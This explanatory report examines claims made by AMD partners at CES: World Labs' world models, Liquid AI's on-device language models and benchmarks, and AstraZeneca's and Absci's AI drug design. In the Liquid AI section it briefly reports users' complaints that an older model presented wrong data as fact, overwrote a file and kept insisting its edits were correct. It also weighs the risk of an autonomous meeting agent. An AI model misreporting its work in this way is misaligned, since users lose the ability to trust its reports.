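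A gain this large within weeks suggests that the first version used the chip inefficiently, as quick ports often do. Engineers can fix that by rewriting kernels to suit the AMD chip. They can also make the model itself faster, for example by using fewer rounds of noise removal, but that would speed it up on Nvidia chips too. Li credited Instinct and ROCm with letting her team test improvements quickly, but did not say which ones they made.

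### From Marble to Atlas

World Labs released a lot in the eleven months after the keynote. In January it launched the World API, which lets other companies generate Marble scenes from their own software. Marble 1.1 followed in April with better lighting and larger scenes, according to Product Hunt's *Marble by World Labs* (2025), whose list of launches runs into 2026. The same month, the company updated Spark, its free program for displaying splats, to stream very large scenes to a browser.

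Li said at CES that robots could learn in digital worlds before entering the real one. In July, World Labs bought SceniX, a robotics company, and a week later it published work on turning real places into simulations for training and testing robots, according to World Labs' dated publication index, *Research & Insights*.

The biggest change was Atlas, a new world model that World Labs introduced on 1 September and released on 12 November. Like RTFM, it generates frames one at a time, but it can also produce an explicit 3D scene, as Marble does, and up to a minute of video at 1440p, a resolution between 1080p and 4K. World Labs said Atlas beat the best specialised models at reconstructing real places from photos. By late November, the company's home page presented Atlas as its central product, with tools for exploring scenes from new viewpoints, changing their lighting and converting splats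 into meshes for games.

A week before the release, World Labs published Frameboy, a demonstration that lets people explore scenes with Atlas in real time. World Labs' *Frameboy* (2026) reports a speed of up to 15 frames a second. That is fast enough to steer through a room, but jerkier than video games, which usually run at 30 or 60. The company says the demonstration needs high-end data-centre hardware and costs more than drawing a scene on the user's own computer.

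Li said at CES that turning a handful of photos into a coherent world that people can explore in real time was no longer a glimpse of the distant future. In January, that took two systems. Marble could build a world from a single photo, but it took minutes. RTFM worked in real time, but World Labs now says it designed RTFM mainly to fill in views between existing ones. Atlas brings these abilities closer together by creating extra views of a scene from one image, which Frameboy then uses as the user explores.

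### Whose chips World Labs uses

World Labs has used both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, but it is unclear how it divides its work between them. RTFM ran on Nvidia's H100 when the public first tried it in October 2025. World Labs (2026) said in September that its partnership with AMD had begun in 2025 with work on both training and inference. Li had mentioned only inference on stage, but the later statement does not show that World Labs trained a whole model on AMD chips. Reuters' *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026) reported that both chipmakers invested in the company in February 2026.

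The launch announcement for Marble did not name a brand of chip, and the one for Frameboy referred only to "cloud GPUs". Li had said in January that AMD's next generation of chips would let World Labs train larger models. Atlas is much larger than RTFM, but World Labs introduced it in the same quarter that AMD first shipped the MI455X in volume, so it was probably trained mostly on older hardware.

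AMD completed its purchase of World Labs on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team*. Li became AMD's chief scientist, reporting to Lisa Su, and the two companies' researchers and engineers are to develop hardware and software together. World Labs now has a strong reason to move its work to AMD chips even where Nvidia's would do it better, so its choice of hardware will be weaker evidence of quality than an independent customer's. But the companies have promised widely accessible open models. If those include RTFM or Atlas, outsiders will be able to compare how fast they run on AMD and Nvidia GPUs.

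## What can Liquid AI's small models do on an AMD laptop?

Liquid AI's models can write text on an AMD laptop about 20 times faster than most people read, without an internet connection. They can also summarise documents and operate other software, although they still fail at many longer tasks. At CES, Ramin Hasani said the new LFM2.5 followed instructions better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Liquid's announcement of the model included no score for Gemini. LFM3, which he promised for later in the year, came out on 27 October 2026. It is unclear whether the features he announced for Zoom have reached customers.

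### Why run a model on a laptop?

Hasani gave privacy, speed and continuity as reasons for running a model on the device. A lawyer can ask a local model about a contract without sending the contract to another company, and the model keeps working on a plane without an internet connection. Running locally also avoids the delay of sending data to a data centre and back, which matters most for short, frequent tasks such as finishing a sentence as someone types. For a long answer, that delay is a small part of the wait, and a data-centre GPU may well finish first.

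Cost is another reason. If customers run the model on their own laptops, the software company avoids the per-token costs that Luma has. The customers pay for the electricity instead, and running the model drains their batteries.

However, a laptop has much less memory than a data-centre GPU and reads it much more slowly. The model therefore has to be small, and small models store less knowledge than large ones.

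### How Liquid's models save memory

In a standard transformer, the design behind most chatbots, each layer has two parts. Attention mixes information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Every attention layer adds to the KV cache, the store of earlier tokens that World Labs had to keep from growing too large in RTFM. On a laptop, the cache uses memory that the browser and other open programs also need.

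Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 16 layers. Only six of the layers use attention. The other ten use a gated short convolution, which mixes each token with the two before it. All 16 layers also have a feed-forward network.

For each token, a convolution layer calculates three lists of numbers, B, C and x, and combines them as follows:

output = W(C ⊙ conv(B ⊙ x))

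The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. The layer multiplies x by B, then takes a weighted sum of this result and those for the two previous tokens. It multiplies the sum by C and applies W, a grid of learned weights. B and C work as gates that the layer calculates from the token itself, so it can let some information through and suppress the rest.

A convolution layer has to store only the two previous tokens, however long the document is. But even ten of these layers in a row would reach back only 20 tokens, so the model relies on its six attention layers to connect a name on page one with a pronoun on page five.

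Each attention layer in the 1.2-billion-parameter model caches 1,024 numbers per token, or about 2 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. The model's six attention layers together store about 12 kilobytes per token, or about 400 megabytes for the longest text the model accepts, 32,768 tokens. If all 16 layers used attention, the cache would take up nearly 1.1 gigabytes, more than the compressed model itself.

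Liquid found this design with an automated search that timed each candidate on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop chip, the Ryzen AI 9 HX 370. The search rejected any candidate that was too slow or used too much memory. More elaborate substitutes for attention did not improve the models' overall quality and usually made them slower.

### How fast can the laptop write?

A model with 1.2 billion parameters takes up 2.4 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. Developers usually round each parameter to 4 bits for use on a laptop, which cuts the model's size to 0.6 gigabytes but can make its answers slightly worse.

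The processor has to read all the model's parameters from memory for each token, so the model's speed can't exceed the memory bandwidth divided by the model's size. A laptop with the HX 370 can typically read about 120 gigabytes a second, so the limit is 50 tokens a second at 16 bits and 200 at 4 bits.

Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2.5* reports a measured speed of 116 tokens a second on that chip, 58% of the ceiling, using 856 megabytes of memory. Part of the shortfall comes from the 4-bit format's scaling factors, which bring the file to about 0.66 gigabytes. Processors also rarely achieve their full memory bandwidth.

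This test ran entirely on the CPU. Liquid's speed table has no results for an AMD GPU or NPU, although the company tunes its models for those too. Its NPU results all come from Qualcomm chips, the fastest of which generated 82 tokens a second. An AMD NPU would probably not generate tokens much faster than the CPU, because both read from the same memory, but it could use less power.

An NPU could help more with reading the prompt. The HX 370's CPU read a prompt at 2,975 tokens a second because it can fetch each parameter once and apply it to many tokens. Speed is then limited mostly by arithmetic, which is what NPUs are designed for. AMD's *AI Everywhere, for Everyone* gives a peak of 60 trillion operations a second for the NPUs in the PC chips the company launched at CES, but warns that this figure may not be typical.

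Liquid's models were not always the fastest of their size on AMD's chip. These are the writing speeds that the *LFM2 Technical Report* gives for the HX 370's CPU, in tokens a second:

| Model | After a 1,000-token prompt | After a 4,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B (Liquid AI) | 99.7 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B (Meta) | 97.3 | 73.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B (Google) | 103.6 | 99.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (Alibaba) | 60.8 | 38.5 |

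Llama, a standard transformer, is almost as fast as LFM2 after the short prompt, but it slows by 24% after the long one. LFM2, which has a smaller cache, slows by only 11% as a result. Gemma slows even less because most of its attention layers cover only a limited stretch of the preceding text. Liquid later adopted this approach in LFM3.

More memory bandwidth raises the maximum speed at which a model can generate text. AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, for larger laptops and small desktops, has roughly twice the HX 370's bandwidth. Its CPU runs a Liquid model with 2.6 billion parameters at 113 tokens a second, according to Liquid's article on Hugging Face, *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026). Apple's M5 Max reached 220. In *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio*, Kampman (2026) also found that an Apple chip, the M4 Max, generated text faster than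 AMD's, but cautioned that bandwidth isn't the only factor.

Liquid can also avoid this limit with a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) describes one released in October that has 24 billion parameters and uses 2 billion per token. At 4 bits, it fills about 12 gigabytes of memory, but the processor reads only about 1 gigabyte per token. A laptop with enough memory can therefore run a much larger model at nearly the speed of a small one.

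### The comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro

Liquid released LFM2.5 in January in five variants: a base model for developers to adapt, one trained to follow instructions, one for Japanese, one that also handles images, and one that handles speech. Liquid trained the underlying model on 28 trillion tokens, up from 10 trillion for LFM2.

Hasani compared the model with DeepSeek's models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model for much of 2025, but didn't name a test or a specific DeepSeek model. In its announcement, Liquid reports three tests of instruction following, but compares LFM2.5 only with open models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. LFM2.5 scored 86.23 on IFEval, against 80.08 for the best of those rivals. It scored 47.33 on the harder IFBench, almost twice the best rival's 24.93. These are excellent results for such a small model, but they don't support the claim about Gemini.

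The claim could still be true of one test, because small models can do surprisingly well at this skill. In October, Liquid's 1.7-billion-parameter LFM3 scored 73.03 on IFBench, while a Qwen model more than five times its size scored 48.84.

But such comparisons depend heavily on how the tester runs the models, so a lead of a few points in a company's own table means little. In August, Liquid gave the same Qwen model, Qwen3.5-9B, a score of 56.47 on IFBench. Liquid's score for that model on Multi-IF, which tests how well a model follows instructions over several turns of a conversation, rose from 62.55 in August to 84.44 in October.

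Tests like IFEval are also narrow, because they use instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. If a user asks for a summary of a contract in exactly three bullet points, a model can pass by writing three bullet points that are all wrong. LFM2.5 scored only 14 on a set of competition mathematics problems from 2025, and 38.89 on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing earns about 25. Someone choosing between LFM2.5 and Gemini for general work would also need to know how they compare in mathematics and science.

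### The agent that goes to meetings

Hasani demonstrated what he called a proactive agent, which offers to do a task before anyone asks. In the demonstration, a sales leader is working on a spreadsheet on an AMD laptop when a meeting reminder appears. The agent offers to attend on the user's behalf, and when the user agrees, it does so while they carry on with the spreadsheet. It can then summarise the discussion, go through the user's emails and draft replies. Hasani described this as a "reference design", an example of what developers could build. It used LFM3, which Liquid had not yet released.

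Lisa Su interrupted to ask, "Are you sure we can trust this agent?" Hasani replied, "I think." When Su said she was a little worried, he assured her that everything ran offline on the laptop, under the user's control, and that the agent would not "go rogue".

His answer addresses privacy better than trust. Running an agent locally keeps the user's emails away from a cloud provider, but the agent could still write an inaccurate summary or promise a customer a discount. It also cannot attend a video call entirely offline, and everyone on the call hears whatever it says.

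The summary is the easiest part to believe, since Liquid AI already lists LFM2-2.6B-Transcript, a model that summarizes meetings privately on the device. An hour of talk is roughly 12,000 tokens. At the speeds Liquid measured for its general LFM2 model of that size, the HX 370 would need about 10 seconds to read the transcript and another 11 to write a 500-token summary. It would take somewhat longer in practice because the model slows down on long texts, but that is still quick enough to be useful.

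Hasani also said that Liquid was working with Zoom to bring "these features" to its platform, but gave no date. In March 2026, Zoom (2026) introduced its own custom agents, which carry out tasks in Zoom's and other companies' software. On 1 June it launched ZoomMate. According to Zoom's announcement (2026), ZoomMate uses the content of conversations to prepare presentations and do work in programs such as Salesforce and Slack.

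These products do some of the follow-up work that Hasani demonstrated, but they may not have come from the collaboration. Zoom combines models from several suppliers and highlighted Nvidia's Nemotron models for AI Companion 3.0, its main assistant. It is unclear whether any Zoom product uses a Liquid model or can send an agent to a meeting from the user's own laptop.

### What LFM3 achieved

Hasani had promised that LFM3 would take in text, images and sound, and answer in text or speech in ten languages, with a delay of less than a tenth of a second for audio and video. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) announced six models of around 2 billion parameters each. One handles text, one images, one sound and one all three, and the other two are for making decisions. Liquid therefore kept its promise to release a multimodal LFM3 in 2026, but the announcement's highlights mention neither the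 ten languages nor the delay.

The text model, LFM3-1.7B, has 24 layers. Thirteen are convolutions, which now cover seven tokens instead of three. Six use full attention, and the other five use attention limited to a window of 256 tokens. Liquid says LFM3, adjusted for its larger size, is as fast as LFM2 on short prompts and about 25% faster with 8,000 tokens in memory. On that basis, it should write about 80 tokens a second on the HX 370. It accepts up to 256,000 tokens, eight times as many as LFM2.

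LFM3 is much better than its predecessors at operating software. On WebArena-Verified, which tests tasks in a web browser, it scored 38.42, compared with 3.02 for the older but larger LFM2.5-2.6B and 28.94 for Qwen3.5-9B. On AutomationBench, which covers business applications, it scored 41.29, compared with 0.94 for LFM2.5-2.6B. The bigger Qwen model scored higher on programming and science questions. LFM3 completes about four in ten browser tasks, so it can be useful if the user checks the results, but it is not ready to work unsupervised.

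Another of Liquid's tests, Claw-Eval, gives an agent everyday tasks and bears directly on Su's question. Its strictest score counts only the tasks that the agent completes in all three attempts. LFM3 scored 51.40, so it succeeded every time on only about half of the tasks.

However, it is much better at declining questions it can't answer correctly. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that lets a model decline a question, LFM3's scores imply about 7 right answers, 7 wrong ones and 86 refusals per 100 questions. LFM2.5-2.6B gave about 9 right answers and 42 wrong ones. Users on Hugging Face had also complained about that older model. One said it had collected data in the wrong format and presented the errors as fact, and another said it had overwritten a file and kept insisting that its edits were correct. These are only two people's experiences, but such mistakes would be serious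 in an agent that answers a sales leader's email.

A laptop user may not get quite the results that Liquid published. Local Model Watch's *「LFM3-1.7B-GGUF」長文脈対応のエージェント向けテキスト生成モデル* (2026), a Japanese guide to the compressed version that came out in November, says that Liquid measured the scores before compression. When LFM3 launched, AMD, which has invested in Liquid, called it well suited to Ryzen AI laptops, and Qualcomm made a similar claim about its own chips.

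Independent tests may soon help buyers choose between them. Artificial Analysis' *Consumer Inference Systems* compares small models on phones. The company tests the models' abilities itself and gathers the speed data with Liquid. It plans to add laptops and workstations in late 2026.

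## How do AstraZeneca and Absci use AMD hardware to design drugs?

AstraZeneca has used AMD's MI300X to train models that propose new drug molecules, and Absci uses Instinct GPUs to score antibody designs before its laboratory makes any of them. Ola Engkvist said AstraZeneca now delivers candidate drugs 50% faster, but he gave no baseline, and there seem to be no published data to support the figure. Sean McClain described two Absci programmes, for hair loss and endometriosis, which both use the antibody ABS-201. By early December 2026, Absci had reported encouraging safety data from volunteers but no results on hair growth, and had postponed its endometriosis trial to mid-2027.

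### From target to approved drug

A drug usually works by attaching to a target, most often a protein involved in the disease, and changing what that protein does. Researchers look for substances that attach to the target, then improve the best ones until they have a candidate drug that is worth testing in people. Paul and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, estimated how long each stage typically takes:

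| Stage | What happens | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | Researchers find substances that attach to the target | 1 |
| Hit to lead | They pick the most promising and confirm that they work in cells | 1.5 |
| Lead optimisation | They adjust potency, safety and other properties, and choose a candidate | 2 |
| Preclinical | They test the candidate in animals and prepare to manufacture it | 1 |
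| Phase 1 | A small group of people, often healthy, takes it to test safety | 1.5 |
| Phase 2 | Patients take it to see whether it works and at what dose | 2.5 |
| Phase 3 | Large trials compare it with a placebo or existing treatment | 2.5 |
| Review | Regulators decide whether to approve it | 1.5 |

Generative models are used mostly in the first three stages, which take 4.5 of the 13.5 years. Halving that time would cut the total by one sixth and bring a drug to patients 2.25 years sooner. It would not help the roughly nine in ten candidates that enter trials and never reach the market. Many of them fail because blocking the target does too little for the disease, which a better molecule cannot fix.

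On stage, Engkvist described AstraZeneca's work on small molecules, compounds like aspirin, which has 21 atoms. Chemists can synthesise them, patients can often take them as tablets, and many are small enough to enter cells. Absci designs antibodies, proteins with about 20,000 atoms that living cells have to manufacture. Patients receive antibodies by injection or infusion, and they act mainly on targets outside cells or on cell surfaces. AstraZeneca also develops antibodies and is one of Absci's customers. In its third-quarter results, Absci (2024) reported that it had delivered AI-designed antibody sequences to AstraZeneca, the first milestone in their collaboration.

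### How REINVENT proposes a molecule

AstraZeneca has published REINVENT, its software for generating small molecules, as open source. Engkvist co-wrote the original paper (Olivecrona and colleagues, 2017) and the paper on the current version, *Reinvent 4* (Loeffler and colleagues, 2024).

REINVENT writes molecules as text. Ethanol, for example, is CCO (two carbon atoms and an oxygen, with the hydrogens left out). At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible symbol and chooses one, much as a chatbot chooses words. The probability of the whole molecule, P, is the product of the probabilities of the chosen symbols.

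In the first stage of training, the model learns from a database of more than a million known molecules. The resulting model, called the prior, generates chemically plausible molecules but isn't tuned to any particular target. In the second stage, the program copies the prior and trains the copy, called the agent, to favour molecules that suit the project.

The program needs a scoring function that rates each molecule from 0 to 1. Chemists build it from several predictions, such as how strongly the molecule will attach to the target, how well it will dissolve and how easy it will be to make. They often multiply the ratings for these properties and take a root, so a molecule rated zero on any property scores zero overall.

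For each molecule that the agent writes, the program calculates a target for its log probability:

target log P = log P(prior) + σ × score

The number σ (sigma) sets how much the score counts. The program squares the difference between this target and the agent's current log P, then adjusts the agent's parameters to reduce the result.

Take two molecules, with natural logarithms and σ set to 10:

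| Molecule | log P(prior) | Score | Target log P |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a familiar type that suits the project badly | −20 | 0.2 | −18 |
| B, an unusual type that suits it well | −24 | 0.9 | −15 |

The prior is about 55 times as likely to write A as B, because their log probabilities differ by 4 and e⁴ is about 55. The agent starts as a copy of the prior, so its squared error is 4 for A and 81 for B, and B influences the first adjustments much more. The agent cannot match every target exactly, because the probabilities of all molecules must add up to 1, but it can reach the right ratios between them, and would then write B about 20 times as often as A.

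With σ at 2, the targets would be −19.6 and −22.2, and the odds would still be about 13 to 1 in favor of A. A higher σ lets the agent move further from known chemistry to raise its score.

That is risky because the score is only a prediction. If the model that predicts binding overrates some odd group of molecules, the agent will learn to write those. Good experimental data reduce the problem. Engkvist said AstraZeneca trains its models on results from several decades of its own experiments, uses the models to assess millions of potential drugs by computer and sends only the best to the laboratory. Rivals can download REINVENT, but they don't have access to those data.

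### What AstraZeneca ran on AMD chips

AMD (2025) reported in August 2025 that its Silo AI team had helped AstraZeneca move three models from a system based on Nvidia GPUs to the MI300X. One was REINVENT 4. Another, SemlaFlow, generates molecules as three-dimensional arrangements of atoms. The third, SwinUNETR, marks out structures such as tumours in medical scans and is not used to design molecules.

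After the move, AMD's engineers tuned the software. They cut SemlaFlow's training time by 49%, making it almost twice as fast, and made REINVENT an average of 41% faster across four set-ups. SwinUNETR trained up to 1.8 times as fast. But AMD compared each tuned model with an untuned one on the same chip, so these gains, like World Labs' fourfold gain, don't show whether AMD's chip outperforms Nvidia's.

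In the REINVENT test, AMD timed transfer learning, in which the model trains on a small set of molecules and learns to generate similar ones. The test also left out the scoring loop described above, where the GPU may be idle much of the time because some scoring functions use slow simulations of how a molecule fits into its target. REINVENT's basic generator has only a few million parameters, so it needs hardly any of the MI300X's memory.

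AMD said the models ran without code changes, as expected of PyTorch programs. Hannes Loeffler, the AstraZeneca researcher who led the *Reinvent 4* paper, said more cautiously that the team had made no "significant changes".

For this small project, AstraZeneca used an MI300X node (normally a server with eight GPUs) at TensorWave, the cloud company that Luma also uses. AMD said the two companies were exploring further work together. At CES five months later, Engkvist did not say how much the work had grown or which models it involved.

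### Are AstraZeneca's drugs really arriving 50% faster?

Engkvist's 50% refers to how quickly AstraZeneca delivers candidate drugs, so it isn't comparable to the 49% cut in SemlaFlow's training time. If a project spent four weeks of its 4.5 years training generators, a 49% cut would save about two weeks.

Making molecules, testing them and deciding what to make next takes up most of the time before a project has a drug candidate. Engkvist said the models reduce the number of experiments, which would shorten this process. If each batch of molecules takes two months to make and test, a project that needs 12 batches instead of 24 would finish two years earlier, regardless of which company made the GPUs.

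"50% faster" is still ambiguous. It could mean half the time, which would cut 4.5 years to 2.25, or one and a half times the speed, which would cut it to three. Engkvist also didn't say when AstraZeneca starts measuring, which years it compared or how many projects it counted. Projects with well-understood targets move faster than the rest, so the figure could change because the company chose easier targets.

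He credited a "new way of working" across the small-molecule pipeline, which presumably includes changes to laboratories and teams as well as generative AI. AMD's part in the 50% must be minor at most, because AstraZeneca had been publishing on REINVENT since 2017 and the work AMD described in 2025 began on Nvidia GPUs.

Engkvist's other claim, that the new approach also improves clinical success, is even harder to test. By the typical times above, a candidate that AstraZeneca chose in 2022 would only be finishing Phase 2 in 2027. AstraZeneca's success rate had also risen sharply before then. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan et al., 2018) reported that the share of candidates that got through Phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016, and credited stricter decisions about which targets, patients and projects to pursue. A fair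 test of generative AI would have to use that higher rate as its baseline.

### How Absci designs an antibody

An antibody is shaped like a Y. Six flexible loops at the tip of each arm form the surface that grips the target, and changing the amino acids in those loops changes what the antibody binds to. Traditionally, researchers immunise animals or search huge collections of random antibodies, then improve whatever they find. McClain compared this to looking for a needle in a haystack and said Absci instead creates the antibody it wants.

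The work starts with the target's three-dimensional structure and a choice of epitope, the patch where the antibody should bind. The choice matters because an antibody can bind firmly to a protein without blocking its function. A generative model then generates antibody loops whose shape and chemistry should fit the patch, along with amino acid sequences that should fold into those loops. Other models predict the structure of each antibody bound to the target and rank the designs.

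The highest-ranked designs go to the laboratory. Scientists order DNA that encodes them, put it into cells and collect the antibodies that the cells produce. They measure how tightly each one binds and whether it has the intended effect on living cells. They also reject antibodies that clump together, break down in storage or stick to unrelated molecules. Absci (2026) described this process in its August results as a continuous loop, in which the laboratory's measurements improve the models for the next round. The same release listed a new paper in the journal *mAbs* on predicting which variants won't stick to unrelated molecules.

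Absci's published work gives an idea of how many designs fail. Shanehsazzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking de novo antibody design with generative artificial intelligence*, designed new loops for trastuzumab, a breast cancer antibody. They screened more than 400,000 variants in the lab, using cells that each made a different variant. They then measured 421 binders precisely and found three that bound the target more tightly than trastuzumab. This was a success for the method, though the team started from an antibody that already worked.

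### A million "drugs" a day

McClain's figure of a million drugs a day is about 12 a second. He was talking about inference, so he almost certainly meant that computers score a million designs a day, not that the laboratory makes them, and none of these designs is a drug yet.

The rate is plausible, but hard to interpret because McClain did not give the number of GPUs or the method. A million a day would take about 116 GPUs if each needed ten seconds to predict and score one structure, but only two if a simpler model took a tenth of a second. McClain also did not say how many of the designs Absci goes on to make.

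A million designs a day is also a tiny fraction of the possibilities. One antibody loop with 12 positions, each filled by one of 20 amino acids, has about 4 quadrillion versions. Scoring them all at that rate would take 11 million years. Absci therefore depends on its generator to propose good designs.

Finding designs that work depends just as much on the accuracy of the scores as on the number of designs scored. Suppose 100 designs in a million would work, and the scoring model selects half of those and 1% of the bad ones. The laboratory would receive 50 good designs and about 10,000 bad ones, so only about one in 200 would work. Scoring two million designs would double both numbers but leave that proportion unchanged. If a better model selected only 0.1% of the bad designs, about one in 21 would work. Faster GPUs help Absci most if it uses the extra computing power to make better predictions.

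### Why the MI355X's memory could help

McClain said the MI355X's memory would let Absci "contextualize the biology" as never before and create better models. He may have meant that a model could process more of an antibody's surroundings, such as a whole cluster of proteins instead of one fragment.

Absci's models would need a lot of memory if they resemble AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2 keeps a list of numbers for every pair of amino acids and checks the pairs against each other in threes, because the distances between three points have to form a possible triangle. The number of triples grows with the cube of the protein's length. A protein with 3,000 amino acids has 27 billion triples, and storing four 2-byte numbers for each takes 216 gigabytes. That fits in the MI355X's 288 gigabytes of memory but not in the MI300X's 192. The older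 MI300X could still do the job, perhaps more slowly, if engineers calculated the triples in pieces to avoid storing them all at once.

Many antibody problems are much smaller. The outer part of the prolactin receptor, the target of ABS-201, has about 210 amino acids, and the part of an antibody that binds to it has about 230. By the same calculation, this pair needs less than 1 gigabyte of memory. For such a target, extra memory mainly lets a GPU process many designs together. Extra memory would help more in training, when the GPU must keep intermediate results from every layer until it has calculated how to adjust the parameters.

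### ABS-201 for hair loss

On stage, McClain said AI had an opportunity to "cure baldness" in the near future. He meant androgenetic alopecia, the common hereditary form of hair loss, which affects about 80 million Americans. Absci's ABS-201 blocks the receptor for prolactin, a hormone best known for its role in producing breast milk. Prolactin also acts on hair follicles, and Absci hopes that blocking its receptor will make dormant follicles grow hair again.

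Before CES, ABS-201 had regrown hair in mice better than minoxidil, one of the two drugs that American regulators have approved for pattern baldness. In March 2026, Absci (2026) said that the antibody had also stimulated hair growth in human tissue kept alive outside the body. Neither result shows that it will regrow hair in people with the condition.

Absci is now testing that in a trial called HEADLINE, and Absci (2025) announced the first doses in December 2025. The trial can enrol up to 227 healthy adults and randomly assigns them ABS-201 or a placebo, without telling them or the investigators which. In the first part, volunteers received one dose into a vein. In the second, people with hereditary hair loss receive repeated injections under the skin, at 300, 600 or 1,200 milligrams. The trial mainly tests safety, but the investigators also count hairs in a marked area of scalp and measure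 their width and colour.

Absci (2026) reported the first results in June 2026, from the 32 volunteers in the single-dose part of the trial. None had a serious side effect. Sixteen had at least one medical complaint, all mild except for one moderate headache, and complaints were least common at the highest dose. But Absci reported the drug and placebo groups together to keep the trial blind. Three volunteers received ABS-201 for every one on placebo, so only 24 had received the drug, far too few to reveal an uncommon side effect.

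In the trial, ABS-201 also had an estimated half-life of at least 65 days, so about a seventh of a dose would remain in the body after 26 weeks. Absci therefore thinks that two or three injections over six months could be enough, which would be much more convenient than a daily pill or lotion. However, the drug would also be slow to clear if a patient had a bad reaction. The estimate is still provisional because it relied partly on 56 days of follow-up in the lower-dose groups, which is less than one half-life.

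Hair counts after 13 weeks are due in December 2026 and the full 26-week results in early 2027, according to *Absci (NASDAQ:ABSI) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results* (Ryder, 2026). Absci's managers called the first set "directional" and said it would not change the trial. They also cited consumer research suggesting that a gain of 30 to 35 hairs per square centimetre at 26 weeks could make the treatment popular. That is a high bar, since Kaufman and colleagues (1998) found a gain over placebo of about 21 hairs per square centimetre after a year in the main trials of finasteride, the other approved drug.

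Pharmaceutical Technology reports that Absci hopes to go straight to Phase 3 in 2027 if the results are good, subject to talks with regulators. Even then, approval would probably be several years away.

AMD can take little credit for ABS-201, although McClain said on stage that Absci's work "wouldn't be possible" without AMD's computing power. AMD invested $20 million in Absci only about a year before CES. Pharmaphorum's *AMD shadows NVIDIA with a move into AI drug discovery* reported the investment alongside an agreement for Absci to use AMD's chips. Absci gave volunteers the first doses of ABS-201 within that year. Setting up production of an antibody and testing it in animals usually takes longer than that, so Absci had almost certainly designed ABS-201 before it had AMD's chips. The hardware could matter more for the antibodies Absci designs next.

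### ABS-201 for endometriosis

Endometriosis, in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, affects up to one in ten women and often causes severe pain. When Absci set up an advisory board for the programme, McClain said existing drugs work by suppressing hormones, so patients have to choose between treating the disease and keeping their fertility. Because ABS-201 works through prolactin, Absci hopes it can relieve the disease without stopping ovulation.

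The published evidence so far comes from mice. Absci's *The Pre-clinical Science Behind ABS-201 for Endometriosis* reports that treated mice showed less pain and had lower levels of three molecules that drive inflammation than untreated mice. Mice do not normally get endometriosis, so researchers create it by transplanting tissue. A treatment that works in these mice can easily fail in women.

The next step is a Phase 2 trial called STORYLINE. According to an outline Absci (2026) published in September, it will enrol women with surgically confirmed endometriosis and moderate to severe pain. In August, Absci expected to start the trial in the fourth quarter of 2026 and have results in the second half of 2027. Ryder reported that by November the company had moved the start to mid-2027 because it wants to see the HEADLINE data before choosing the doses. That is a sensible reason to wait six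 months or more, but results in 2027 now look very unlikely.

Absci had $173.7 million at the end of September and expects this to last into the second half of 2028. The drug company Eli Lilly invested $40 million in Absci in June but did not acquire any rights to ABS-201.

Absci's earlier antibody, ABS-101, shows that a well-designed drug may still not be competitive. In its first trial, ABS-101 lasted longer in the body than the first generation of rival drugs, according to an investor call covered in Intrinsic Alpha's *Absci Corporation*. But newer rivals were also designed to last longer, and Absci said on the same call that it was speeding up development of ABS-201.

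### Do AI-designed drugs succeed more often?

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 drugs from companies that specialise in AI had succeeded in Phase 1. That success rate of 88% is well above the historical average of roughly 40 to 65%. In Phase 2, four of ten had succeeded, which is about average.

This pattern makes sense because Phase 1 mostly tests whether people can tolerate a drug and how their bodies process it, and designers can predict both using data from thousands of earlier molecules. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on the disease and which a molecule generator cannot predict. The numbers are small, though, and four successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. AI companies may also have done well in Phase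 1 partly because many of them chose familiar targets.

Two later results are encouraging. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, tested rentosertib, a drug that AI helped to design and whose target AI helped to choose. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so a larger trial needs to confirm the benefit. In December 2025, the drug company Takeda announced that zasocitinib had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials in psoriasis. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition.

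A stricter test would compare an AI-designed drug with a conventional one for the same target, and ABS-201 may make that possible. HMI-115, an antibody that Hope Medicine licensed from Bayer, also blocks the prolactin receptor and has been through trials in hair loss and endometriosis. If the two antibodies work equally well, their success is mainly due to the choice of target. If ABS-201 grows more hair or needs fewer injections, Absci will have much better evidence that its way of designing antibodies makes a difference to patients.

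## Why do Illumina's DNA sequencers contain AMD chips?

Illumina's largest sequencers can read more than a hundred human genomes in one run, and AMD chips inside them analyse the results. FPGAs do the most repetitive calculations, while EPYC processors handle much of the rest. Illumina uses these chips every day, as Jacob Thaysen said at CES. But it also sells a server with Intel processors and has been adapting its software to Nvidia's GPUs, so he exaggerated when he called AMD's chips "the only way" to process the data.

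### How a sequencer reads DNA

The human genome is about three billion letters long. The letters A, C, G and T stand for DNA's four chemical bases. Illumina's machines can't read a chromosome from end to end, so laboratory staff break the DNA from many cells into fragments a few hundred letters long and load them onto a glass slide. The machine copies each fragment into a cluster of identical strands, which gives off enough light for a camera to record.

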